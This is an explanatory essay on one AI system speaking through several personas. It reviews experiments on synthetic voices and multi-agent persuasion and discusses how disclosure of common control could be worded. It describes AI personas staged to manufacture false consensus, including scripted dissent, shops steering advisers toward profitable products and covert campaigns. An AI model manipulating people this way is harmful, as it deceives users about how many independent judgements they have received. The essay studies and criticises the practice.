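# One AI system speaking through many apparent personalities: honesty and accountability

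## What it means for one system to speak as many

A single AI system can take part in a conversation under several names, each with its own voice and apparent opinions, and people may mistake them for separate sources. Educational software, commercial products and covert political campaigns all use this technique. It raises questions about honesty and accountability, namely what the audience should know about the arrangement and who is responsible for what each character says.

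A simple case shows most of the difficulty. A shopper on a kitchenware website asks which kettle to buy, and one program writes replies from three "advisers", each with a photograph: a cook, an engineer and a bargain hunter. All three recommend the same kettle.

The shopper can be mistaken in two ways. She may believe that the advisers are people, or she may know that they are AI but still believe that three of them judged the kettles independently and reached the same view. AI disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, for example with a badge reading "AI assistant" beside each photograph. This corrects only the first mistake. Correcting the second requires disclosure of common control, which means telling people that one party runs all the voices.

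### How one program writes three answers

One language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, produces all the advisers' replies. The website's developer writes separate instructions, called a prompt, for each adviser. In one prompt, the developer tells the model to answer like a cook who cares about speed, and in another, like an engineer who cares about repairs. The site sends the shopper's question to the model three times, each time with a different prompt, and prints the replies beside the photographs.

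A persona is a name with its own voice and character, and the developer can change it without changing the model. Developers call a model an agent when it works through a task over several steps, usually with its own tools and instructions. An orchestrator is the program, or sometimes another copy of the model, that starts the agents, assigns their roles, and directs or combines their output.

Sharing a model among agents is common. *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) notes that orchestrated systems often run several agents on one underlying model, distinguished only by a prompt or a little extra training. *Lilo* (2026) describes a sandbox in which children practise handling conflict in online chat. All its characters ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the developers distinguished them only through prompts and orchestration.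 The orchestrator reads the conversation at every turn. It lowers the difficulty by one level after two or three constructive messages in a row, and has a mentor character reply when a child writes something abusive.

An orchestrator can be a set of rules rather than a character, as in *Think-Before-Speak* (2026), which simulates group discussions. At each step, the orchestrator has every agent reason over the dialogue so far and form an intention to respond, then selects one speaker and broadcasts its words to the rest. Readers of the public dialogue see what that speaker says but not the other agents' intentions, so whoever writes the selection rule has some control over how much disagreement reaches them.

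The orchestrator also determines what information each persona has. *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025) describes a group chat in which each agent has private background material but all of them share the conversation history. Only Alice replies to a message addressed to her, while a general question may draw replies from everyone, sometimes one after another in random order. In that case, the second agent receives the first one's answer before producing its own. If the kettle site works like this, the engineer's agreement with the cook is partly a response to the cook's answer.

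*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) uses "multi-persona" to describe what the user sees and "multi-agent" to describe how the work is divided. A single run of a model can write a panel discussion, and a single named assistant can have a dozen agents behind it, so the number of names on a screen is a poor guide to how much separate work went on.

### Four links between voices

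"It's all the same AI" can mean that the voices share a model, a controller, a body of information or an interest. Voices can share one of these without sharing the others.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two rival kitchenware shops can rent the same model and use it to promote competing kettles. The two assistants may well make some of the same mistakes, but nobody decides what both recommend.

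The controller is the person, organisation or system that decides what a set of personas says, and one controller can use many models. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, follow earlier work in dividing an agent into parts that an operator can swap one by one: the model, the orchestration code, the memory, the prompt, the tools and the context in which it runs. They point out that one agent's name may conceal several sub-agents on different models. The kettle site could run its cook on Claude, its engineer on GPT and its bargain hunter on Gemini, and still control all three by instructing them to recommend whichever kettle earns the shop the most. A controller can also use no AI, as when one person types into five accounts.

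Shared information requires neither of these. Four strangers, each thinking and typing for themselves, may post opinions after reading the same university study. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) found in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* that readers take a shared source into account only when the posters have plainly relied on it. Conversely, the agents in the construction-site chat have one controller but different private material to draw on.

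Separate speakers can share an interest. Two bloggers who have never met may test different kettles in different kitchens but both earn commission from one manufacturer, so their errors will tend to favor that manufacturer. One controller can also run voices that serve opposed interests, as a marketplace does if its software bargains for both the buyer and the seller.

The controller is the link that matters most for accountability, because the controller could have made the voices say something else. All four links can matter to a shopper judging whether the kettle is any good, because each can make voices agree for reasons other than the truth of what they say.

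### What agreement is worth

Suppose the shopper starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the kettle will last five years. Each source is three times as likely to claim that it will if the claim is true as if it is false. When one source makes the claim, she multiplies her odds by three, following Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Her odds are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

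If five independent sources assert the claim, she multiplies by three five times:

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Odds of 243 to 1 are a probability of 99.6%. If one source speaks through all five voices, the first voice still multiplies her odds by three. The other four would have agreed with it whether the claim was true or false, so they leave her odds at 3 to 1. If the controller sells the kettle and would have praised it regardless, even the first voice is no evidence, and her odds stay at 1 to 1 whether she hears five voices or fifty.

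In practice she seldom knows which of these situations she is in, and even a small doubt can greatly reduce how confident she should be. The ratio of three would hold, for example, if a source asserted the claim 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Five independent sources would then all assert a true claim about 7.8% of the time and a false one about 0.03% of the time. One source behind five names would produce the same unanimity 60% and 20% of the time. If she allows a one-in-ten chance that a single source is behind the names, five agreeing voices bring her only to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. If that single source would be a seller who praises the kettle regardless, they bring her to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Unanimity is much more common when one party writes all the answers, so seeing it should raise her suspicion along with her confidence. The effect is large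 over a wide range of rates.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the sense of "independent" used in this arithmetic. Two people's views are independent if, once we suppose the claim true, learning one view does not change the probability of the other, and the same holds once we suppose the claim false. One independent view can still be a guide to another, because good judges often agree just by being right. Two people who are each correct five times in six, for example, must agree at least two thirds of the time. At the other extreme, when the second opinion depends completely on the first, anyone who knew the set-up and the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty, so the two together are worth only as much as the first alone.

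Agreement may add no evidence even when nobody has copied anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chicken by the same rule about its strut, which is right 90% of the time and never misapplied. Even if they all discovered the rule separately, their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's. Lahno reaches a related result in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*: a majority of equally competent experts who judge independently of each other need not be authoritative if they all work from the same evidence. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes behind the opinions, including shared evidence.

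Some philosophers think the discount for dependence goes too far. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle behind it, and Barnett's paper is largely a reply to another critic, Jennifer Lackey. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answer but looks it over first. Lackey thinks his agreement then counts for something. Barnett accepts that it does, provided Chad might have changed the answer. If Beth is right five times in six, the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. If Chad catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement raises those odds to 10 to 1.

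This seems right, so voices under common control do not automatically count as one. The engineer persona's agreement with the cook's claims adds support for those claims if the kettle site has the engineer test them against the technical data and would publish a rejection, but not if the site has fixed the verdict beforehand.

Staged disagreement adds no information either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer if it lands on one to five, and writes the opposite if it lands on six. He is right more often than not, but his answer is worthless to someone who already has Beth's. A site that made one adviser occasionally dissent for realism would be doing much the same. Ghosh and colleagues ask that the plurality of such interfaces be "substantive rather than theatrical". The die example gives that phrase a fairly exact meaning: a persona's dissent is theatrical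 if it has no connection with whether the claim is true.

### True sentences and a false impression

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. This definition requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission alone. To deceive, on the traditional account, is to intentionally cause someone to have a belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do that by staying silent, by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by saying something true. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him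 the night before. Mary has misled John, or tried to, without lying.

The advisers, as a group, can mislead without saying anything false, as Mary did. The cook writes that the kettle boils a litre in three minutes, the engineer that it has a five-year guarantee, and the bargain hunter that it costs less than any other kettle of its size in the shop. Even if all of this is true, the shopper comes away thinking that three parties examined the kettles and separately chose this one, which is false. No adviser said so. The photographs and job titles gave her that impression, much as the wedding ring does, and a fact-checker going through the answers line by line would find nothing to correct. If the engineer had written "I reached this view on my own", the site would have told the shopper something false as well as misleading her.

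Both definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, and it is debatable whether a language model has any. The case does not depend on that, because whoever designed the three advisers had both, and the encyclopedia allows that people can lie to other people through machines, as when someone types false answers into a cash machine. The designer may have meant no harm. A designer who thought that three faces would look friendlier than one has not deceived anybody on the traditional definition. Many philosophers would still say that the design misleads, since they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent, and the shopper is mistaken in the same way whatever the designer intended.

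Saul reports in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that many people find it natural to think misleading is better than lying, while others consider this preference deeply misguided, though all sides accept that the two are distinct. The distinction matters little to the shopper, because she is just as wrong about the odds whether a sentence or a layout caused her mistake.

Novelists and actors who speak as several characters are not lying, because they don't intend the audience to believe what the characters say. Ghosh and colleagues propose something similar for chatbots, a screen on which four labelled characters, including a Skeptic and an Optimist, answer the same question side by side. A user who understands that one system is playing all four parts has no false belief about how many sources there are. But speaking as a character does not by itself rule out lying. According to the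 encyclopedia, an actor who delivers a scripted line about dying so that the audience will think he really is dying has lied on the traditional definition. Openly labelled personas can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues warn of an interface with apparently plural voices that its makers have engineered to push users towards one conclusion. Users might know that one company runs the Skeptic and still assume that the Skeptic could disagree with that conclusion.

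The older term "sockpuppet" covers some cases in which the controller wants the audience to think there are more speakers than there are. A sockpuppet is an account presented as a separate person while its controller also speaks through other accounts. A writer who uses only one pseudonym does not have a sockpuppet, because the pseudonym hides the writer's name without adding another speaker.

Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous view of many unconnected people. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots". Such a campaign may use sockpuppets, or it may pay real people to post once each under their own names without disclosing the payment.

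## Experiments with several synthetic voices on one computer

A controller who adds speakers without adding arguments hopes that the number of speakers alone will persuade people. The social psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty tested this with human speakers. In their 1981 experiments, three speakers who gave one argument each persuaded listeners more than one speaker who gave the same three arguments. Psychologists call this the multiple source effect.

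The usual explanation for the multiple source effect is that listeners think harder about an argument when a new person presents it. *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech* (Lee and Nass, 2004) lists the conditions under which earlier researchers had found the effect. Each source has to give a different, convincing argument, and the audience has to see or hear the sources directly and believe they are independent. Distraction seems to remove the advantage, which fits the explanation that it comes from extra thought. *The Influence of Cues to Consensus Quantity and Quality* (Simmonds, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Harkins and Petty that one speaker can persuade heavily distracted listeners as well as three can.

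In 1987, Harkins and Petty examined independence again by telling some listeners that the speakers had worked together as a committee. Alister and colleagues report that these listeners gave several sources no more weight than one. They still heard from several speakers, so the advantage of having several must have depended on what listeners assumed about how the speakers had reached their views. The experiment comes close to testing a disclosure of common control, but committee members can disagree with each other and resign, while a controller's personas can do so only if the controller wants them to.

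### Telling "self" from "other" by voice

A computer can produce a multiple source effect only if people treat its voices as separate parties. Clifford Nass and Jonathan Steuer tested whether people do this in *Voices, Boxes, and Sources of Messages* (1993), an experiment with 88 students. A computer tutored each student, who then heard a spoken evaluation of the tutor's performance. The evaluation used the tutor's voice or a different one, came from the same computer or another, and either praised or criticised the tutor. This made eight versions of the session (a 2×2×2 design).

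The method relies on the familiar social rule that praise from someone else counts for more than self-praise. If students regard the evaluator as a second party, they should find its praise of the tutor more believable than the same praise from the tutor. They did so when the voice changed, treating two voices from one machine as two parties and one voice from two machines as a single party. A companion paper, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), also reports that people treated different voices as distinct agents. Its participants found praise of another friendlier than self-praise, and criticism of another less friendly than self-criticism.

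The machine itself may also be a cue. A Stanford University News Service press release on this research quotes Nass as saying that in another experiment, where two computers used the same voice, each machine had its own social role. The research therefore doesn't establish that people ignore which machine is speaking. The safer conclusion is that a change of voice was enough to create a second party in the listener's mind, even when both voices plainly came from one machine.

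These students were used to computers, and the press release also notes that people rarely say they think a computer is human. The students' answers followed the social rule anyway. Nass saw a practical use for this, and the abstract of his talk *Computers Are Social Actors* mentions using voice "to create low-overhead agents". The kettle shop does roughly the same with photographs and job titles.

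### Five voices reading book reviews

Lee and Nass then tested whether artificial voices can sell something. They built a web page modelled on Amazon's, offering three novels that few participants would know. Each novel came with five favourable customer reviews, taken from Amazon and edited, which a speech synthesiser read aloud. Twenty students heard one voice read all the reviews, and another twenty heard five voices, each of which read one review of each book.

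The five voices were all male, because earlier studies had shown that people respond to the apparent gender of a synthetic voice. Three came from the same software and differed only a little in pitch and speed, but a pre-test had confirmed that listeners could tell all five apart. In the one-voice group, a fifth of the students heard each voice, so the result could not depend on one voice being especially pleasant.

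After hearing the reviews of a book, the students rated on ten-point scales how likely they were to buy or recommend it, how much they would enjoy it, and how good they thought it was. They also predicted what other readers would think. At the end, they rated the website's credibility and answered questions about social presence, the feeling that other intelligent beings are there.

Synthetic speech in 2004 sounded obviously artificial, but the students might still have mistaken the voices for distorted recordings of real people. Lee and Nass therefore repeated the experiment with forty new students. Before it began, these students read an explanation of how speech synthesis works and how one system can generate many voices. They then typed a sentence into a demonstration site and heard it in different voices.

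| Average rating | One voice | Five voices | One voice, after the lesson | Five voices, after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own opinion of the books | 4.51 | 5.63 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Expected opinion of other readers | 4.99 | 5.93 | 5.30 | 6.08 |
| Social presence | 2.83 | 4.26 | 2.69 | 4.27 |
| Credibility of the website | 4.29 | 5.19 | 4.98 | 4.71 |

The five voices raised listeners' opinion of the books by 1.12 points without the lesson and by 0.98 points with it. Both groups heard the same words, written by the same number of reviewers, so the content alone gave listeners no reason to rate the books differently. Knowing that the voices were synthetic, and that anyone could make more of them in a minute, seems to have made little difference.

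Lee and Nass think that the extra voices worked by making the listeners imagine several speakers. As evidence, they show that the statistical link between the number of voices and opinion of the books nearly vanishes once they account for social presence. After the lesson, it falls from 0.31 to 0.03, where zero means no link. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the students answered the questions about presence after rating the books, so liking a book could have made its reviewers seem more vivid. Some of the questions, such as how easily the listener could tell one reviewer from another, also come close to measuring the number of voices itself.

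Using several voices had a weak effect on trust in the website in the first experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The second experiment found no such effect, and the one-voice site scored slightly higher. Lee and Nass nevertheless suggest that political and religious websites would become more credible by using several voices, but their figures give little support for this. The voices improved people's opinion of the books, which need not increase trust in whoever presents them.

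Even the main result is less certain than its appearance in both experiments suggests. With twenty people in a group, each of the two differences in opinion is only just statistically significant, and each is compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost nothing to about two points. Pooling the two experiments gives an effect of roughly one point, with a plausible range of about 0.3 to 1.8. The participants were all students, and they gave opinions without spending any money. The effect seems likely to be real, but its size is very uncertain, especially now that synthetic voices can sound like people.

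The bigger limitation for the question of honesty is that the five voices gave a true impression, since five different customers had written the five reviews of each book. In the second experiment, the students learned from the lesson that the voices were artificial, and the effect persisted. That experiment tested AI disclosure, but not whether disclosing common control removes the effect. Testing that would require reviews by one author, read in five voices to listeners who know that one person wrote them all.

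Lee and Nass advise designers to use more than one speech engine, arguing that the licence would cost little compared with the persuasive power gained. A few pages later, they warn that a seller could use several synthetic voices to make one person's reviews pass for the opinions of many. Both passages describe the same technique and differ only in whether there were really several reviewers.

### Do people discount shared sources?

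Listeners who find out that several voices come from one source may or may not change their minds. Psychologists have mostly studied this question with news articles and social media posts rather than voices.

People have fair reasons to be impressed by agreement. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) uses simulations and mathematical arguments to show that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, those whose answers converge tend to be more accurate. In its six experiments, with 1,197 participants, people drew this inference themselves. A controller with several personas can exploit that inference by making the personas agree whenever it chooses.

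*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that people fail to check whether sources are independent. It reports five experiments with 240 participants each. In the basic version, people read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for some readers and the same expert for others. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

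| Material | Four sources: points above comparison group | One source cited four times: points above comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan articles, with readers recalling the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan articles, only readers who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
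| Articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, repeating one source had nearly as much effect as adding new ones, and the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. Forgetting was not the cause, since participants recognized the names of the experts they had read about at well above chance. The fourth row is perhaps the most surprising, because half of the participants had said beforehand that articles with separate sources are more believable than articles sharing one, yet their ratings of the claim did not reliably reflect this. That comparison had about forty people per group, though, so the six-point gap could be a real discount that the experiment was too small to confirm.

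The journal abstract of *The Illusion of Consensus* describes people as evaluating consensus "only superficially", but an experiment about a bear sighting complicates this. When the sources were students who said whether they had seen a bear on the school grounds, readers gave four witnesses 19 points more than one witness quoted four times. Readers could discount repeated reports when they understood the reason to, which in this case was that four reports of one person's sighting are still evidence of only one sighting.

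An economic forecast is a harder case, and the readers may have had sensible reasons for their behaviour. Four journalists who all quote the same economist may have chosen her because she is the best. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by using student essays, but acknowledge that readers could have credited students with some judgement too. Alister and colleagues point out that readers may also have assumed that four economists would all be working from the same data, which could explain why four economists did no better than one. It doesn't explain why a single source did better when repeated in four essays than when it appeared in one, even though the Swedish essays all contained the same six facts. The readers probably still overcounted to some extent, unless they took the repetition as a recommendation.

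In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) propose that the illusion appears when people are unsure whether the original sources are independent. They tested this with five posts about a fictitious election. Four predicted that one candidate would win, citing either the same polling company or four different ones, and the fifth disagreed. Readers did find the separate sources more convincing in this case, where it is clear what the evidence is and how each company gathers its own. The team says in UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) that information about how the original sources used evidence can reduce the illusion.

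Alister and colleagues suspected it also mattered that the people writing the polling posts had visibly based their conclusions on the polls. They tested this in three experiments with a little over a hundred people each. Participants rated twelve claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged, before and after reading four posts about each claim that either all supported or all opposed it. The four posts shared either the same news report or four reports of different studies and experts.

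In the first version, four people wrote one post each, and whether they cited one source or four made no difference to how far readers changed their views. The researchers thought the four faces might be distracting readers from the sources, so they ran a second version in which one person wrote all four posts. The number of sources still made no difference. In the third version, different people wrote the posts again, but each linked directly to the university or expert concerned and said that the research had shaped their opinion, with phrases like "Having read about this study". This was the only version in which it mattered whether the sources were separate.

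This third result has become the basis for the claim that people discount dependence when its relevance is clear, but it supports that claim only weakly. The effect was small and its direction varied. Separate sources persuaded more when the posts supported a claim, while a shared source persuaded more when they opposed it. Alister and colleagues compared statistical models by how well they predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The model that took independence into account scored 11,253 and the model without it scored 11,255, where lower is better, so there was almost no difference. The explanation is still attractive because it fits the bear, the polls and the much older committee experiment, but this experiment alone would not establish it.

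### When people can see that one speaker is repeating itself

An audience that learns several voices are under common control is more like readers who can see that one account wrote every post than like readers who learn that the voices share an expert. Simmonds and colleagues tested the single-account case with 103 participants, who rated health claims before and after reading five posts on one side and one post on the other. The five posts made the same argument in different words and came either from five authors or, openly, from one.

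Five authors moved people's ratings by an average of 14.59 points out of 100, and one author posting five times moved them by 11.10, about three quarters as much. When each side had one author and one argument, counting sources or arguments gave people no reason to move towards the author who posted more. People had a good reason for some of the movement, because in two thirds of the trials the five posts came from a medical expert or a health organisation and the opposing post came from a layperson. Credentials had a somewhat larger effect than the number of authors. Individual experts moved people 4.9 points more than non-experts did, while five authors moved them 3.5 points more than one did. The engineer on the kettle site may therefore persuade people more through the job title than by being one of three.

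Newer research suggests that repeating a single source eventually stops making people more confident. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), participants read up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Each post came from a different news outlet, and the posts cited either one expert throughout or a new expert each time. After four posts, the two groups were about equally convinced, as in the earlier studies. After that, confidence kept rising in the group that read new experts but levelled off in the group that read the same one. A second experiment found the same pattern with posts against the crops.

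The levelling off is encouraging, but readers kept the confidence they had gained from the first few posts even after noticing the repetition. The result applies to attentive readers, because the researchers excluded participants whose memory of the experts' names suggested that they had missed the set-up. It also covers only one topic, on which most people have no strong opinion. Customers on a shopping site with three advisers would probably decide well before the repetition had any effect.

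Averages may also hide large differences between people. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had 78 American adults judge 60 real-world claims on a mock social media site, enough answers per person to study individuals. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report from the same research that only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent agreement than to agreement from shared sources. The small average preference came from this minority. A notice that leaves the audience to work out that the voices are not independent may therefore help only about a quarter of them.

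### How to word a disclosure

Several possible notices for the kettle site would be accurate but have little effect. Shoppers who read "Our advisers are AI" would learn roughly what Lee and Nass's students learned in their lesson, and the voices still persuaded those students. "All our advisers run on the same system" would be more useful, but shoppers would still have to work out why it matters. Readers in the Japan experiment also saw the relevant fact, the expert's name, in blue underlined text like a link. Most could remember the name, but it barely affected their ratings.

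In the experiments where people did discount, they could see how the sources had reached the same conclusion and why counting them separately would be a mistake. For example, they heard that three speakers sat on a committee, or knew that only one student saw the bear. A notice for the shop could do the same: "We wrote all three recommendations. The advisers did not test or choose the kettle separately, so please treat them as one opinion." This tells customers who controls the advisers and how that led to the shared verdict, and the last few words state the inference that most people in these studies did not make unaided.

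The notice's wording has to match the particular system. If the engineer persona really can reject the cook's claims, "treat them as one opinion" would understate how much the engineer's agreement is worth, and the notice should describe what the engineer checks and what happens when it objects. If the advisers share a model but different companies instruct them, a notice that they have a single author would be false.

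I would not put much confidence in any exact wording, because nobody in these experiments read a notice about AI personas with one controller. The committee finding is the strongest support for such a notice, and it concerned human speakers. But a shop could easily test its own wording by showing some customers a single adviser who gives all three reasons for buying the kettle, and showing others the three advisers with the notice. If the three advisers still sell more kettles, the number of advisers is probably still influencing customers.

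## A discussion with one, three or five AI agents

Lee and Nass's synthetic voices read reviews that real customers wrote, and listeners could not reply. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, asked whether extra speakers still persuade people when the speakers are AI agents in a live conversation and the audience knows they are AI.

Adults recruited online each chatted by text with one, three or five agents. Before the chat, participants read that they would be talking to that many AI agents. Each agent had a name and a cartoon face, and a separate host agent introduced the topics and called on everyone to speak. The two discussions were about whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. The agents took the participant's side in one discussion and opposed it in the other.

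The researchers wrote the arguments beforehand. A single agent delivered all of them, while groups of three or five agents took turns delivering the same arguments in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-4 model supplied only short reactions to what the participant typed, so participants did not get more arguments from a group than from a single agent.

Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions. When the agents disagreed with them, opinions moved 0.509 points towards a group of three agents and 0.161 points away from a single agent. The movement away from the single agent is too small to distinguish from no movement. With about thirty people in each group, the true gap between one agent and three could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

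On video games, participants' opinions moved 0.327 points towards the agents' position when there were three agents and 0.219 points away from it when there was one. On the other topic, self-driving cars, the number of agents made no measurable difference. Five agents did not move opinion further than three. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents felt like an attack on the participant's freedom to decide, which made some people hold to their views more firmly, a response psychologists call reactance. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not measure reactance, and with groups this small it could easily have missed a real effect of five agents.

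For participants whose agents agreed with them, Song and colleagues looked at polarisation, meaning how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale. Opinions moved 0.580 points further from the middle with five agents, 0.132 points with three and 0.252 points with one. The shift with one agent did not differ significantly from either of the others, so these results do not show that people become steadily more extreme as the number of agents increases.

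Two of these results are also hard to reconcile. If the agents share your view, moving towards them is the same as moving away from the middle, unless you cross to the other side of the scale. Yet the number of agents had a significant effect on polarisation and nothing close to a significant effect on movement towards the agents. The polarisation result is probably the least reliable in the study. Song and colleagues made eight comparisons of opinion, and three were statistically significant.

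The paper gives the number of participants as both 93 and 94. The larger number fits the exclusions, which removed ten of 104 recruits.

### Pressure to agree

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat what others say as evidence about the facts. Under normative influence, they want to meet the group's expectations or avoid being left out. The influence on the shopper on the kettle site is informational if she thinks "three advisers can't all be wrong", and normative if she feels awkward about rejecting what all three like.

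Song and colleagues measured informational and normative influence with questionnaires. Only normative influence differed significantly between the groups. In the discussion of cars, it averaged 3.83 on a seven-point scale with five agents and 3.13 with one. In the discussion of games, it averaged 3.72 with five agents and 2.92 with one. The written answers follow a similar pattern.

| Number of people who… | One agent | Three agents | Five agents |
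|---|---|---|---|
| found the arguments convincing when the agents disagreed with them | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| reported some change of opinion when the agents disagreed with them | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| felt pressure to agree | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Most participants felt no pressure, even with five agents. But one compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Another, who talked with three agents, felt like an outsider "for a split second" when the host remarked that the others all agreed.

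That remark by the host points to a flaw in the design. The arguments were the same in every group, but agents in the larger groups also made a show of unity by praising one another's points, with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more", which a single agent couldn't do. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether three agents who ignored each other would have had the same effect.

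Age may also have contributed. People in the five-agent group were about seven years younger on average than those in the other two groups, and within the five-agent group, younger people reported more pressure. On the cars topic, the age difference could account for perhaps a third of the difference in pressure between five agents and one.

Song and colleagues think participants treated the agents' agreement as weak evidence because people tend to assume that AI agents all draw on the same system or data. If so, participants had already inferred much of what a disclosure of common control would tell them, and the agents still influenced them. A disclosure can correct a false belief about how many opinions there are, but it may do little for someone who already knows there is only one and still dislikes being outnumbered.

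But the evidence for this account is thin. Nobody asked the participants whether they thought the agents were independent. Pressure also fits the results imperfectly, because five agents produced the most pressure but not the largest change of opinion. Participants gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversation had ended, when someone who only wanted to fit in had little reason to keep pretending. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes compliance, which is going along with others, from conversion, which is a genuine change of belief. The shift that Song and colleagues found looks at least partly like conversion.

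### When the question has a right answer

Whether games make young people violent is partly a factual question, but participants could not check the answer, and the survey also asked about regulation. People seem to treat agreement among AI advisers differently when they are trying to get the right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan read a profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They then saw advice from AI advisers and could change their answer.

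Three advisers improved accuracy over one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one in any task.

Unanimity had a strong effect, even when the advisers were wrong. In the income task, some participants started with the right answer and then saw at least two of three advisers choose the wrong one. They kept their own answer 60% of the time if one adviser dissented, but only 21% of the time if all three agreed. The other two tasks showed similar drops. Because there were only two possible answers, the dissenter always agreed with the participant's first answer.

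Some participants treated the agreement as evidence. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Tsuchiya and Baba present this as a counterexample to Song and colleagues' finding that agreement among AI agents has no informational influence. The two results are compatible if the influence of agreement depends on the kind of question. Judging how long a kettle will last is closer to making a prediction than to debating video games, so a shopper may be more inclined than Song and colleagues' participants to count three advisers as three pieces of evidence.

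The participants in Japan had reason to trust a unanimous panel more than a single adviser. Each adviser was a decision tree, a small program that makes a prediction by applying a series of simple tests to the profile. The researchers built all the trees from the same 500 training cases and kept only those that were right on exactly 70% of the test cases. But the trees used the information differently and made different mistakes, so a unanimous panel was right more often than a single tree. Although one team had built every adviser, their agreement was still informative because nobody had fixed the answers in advance.

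Users can't see this from the screen. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* is about the same difficulty: the 2026 paper points out that users see the agreement but not whether the advisers reached it separately or failed together. It proposes comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would split. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions all agree on 37% of them:

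0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37

Independent agents should therefore split on the other 63%. A panel that splits on only 10% of such questions is probably not independent, although a run of easy questions could also produce that figure. The check needs many questions, and a controller who knows about it can defeat it by scripting some disagreements.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some advisers photographs of faces, human names and a chatty tone. This changed neither accuracy nor how much people followed the advice. Each group had only about thirty people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is some evidence that the kettle site's photographs matter less than the apparent agreement.

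### Suspecting a script

None of Song and colleagues' participants learned that one script supplied every agent's arguments. The nearest evidence on how knowing this would affect people comes from people who guessed. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people each discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three agents running on GPT-4o. For some participants, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, only one did. For a third group, one agent opposed them from the start and the other two switched sides later, one at a time.

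On factual claims, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest, and a lone opponent changed them least. Gradual switching raised people's confidence by the end, and Lee and Lee suggest that the growing agreement felt like accumulating evidence. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values.

Participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted often inferred that the agents were coordinating to pressure them, and held to their original view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent. Unexplained switches made others suspect that someone was orchestrating the group.

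This suggests that people resist once they believe the voices are coordinated. But the participants formed these suspicions themselves, and someone who has already rejected an argument has a motive to call it scripted. To test whether suspicion causes resistance, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group about the script.

Song and colleagues' materials would suit the same comparison that the kettle shop could run. One group would talk to one agent, and a second would talk to three agents with this notice: "One team wrote the arguments for all these agents and decided which side they would take." A third group would talk to three agents without the notice, to show how much difference it made. The agents would not praise each other, and the host would not comment on their agreement. Afterwards, participants would say how many separate opinions they thought they had heard and whether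 they had felt any pressure.

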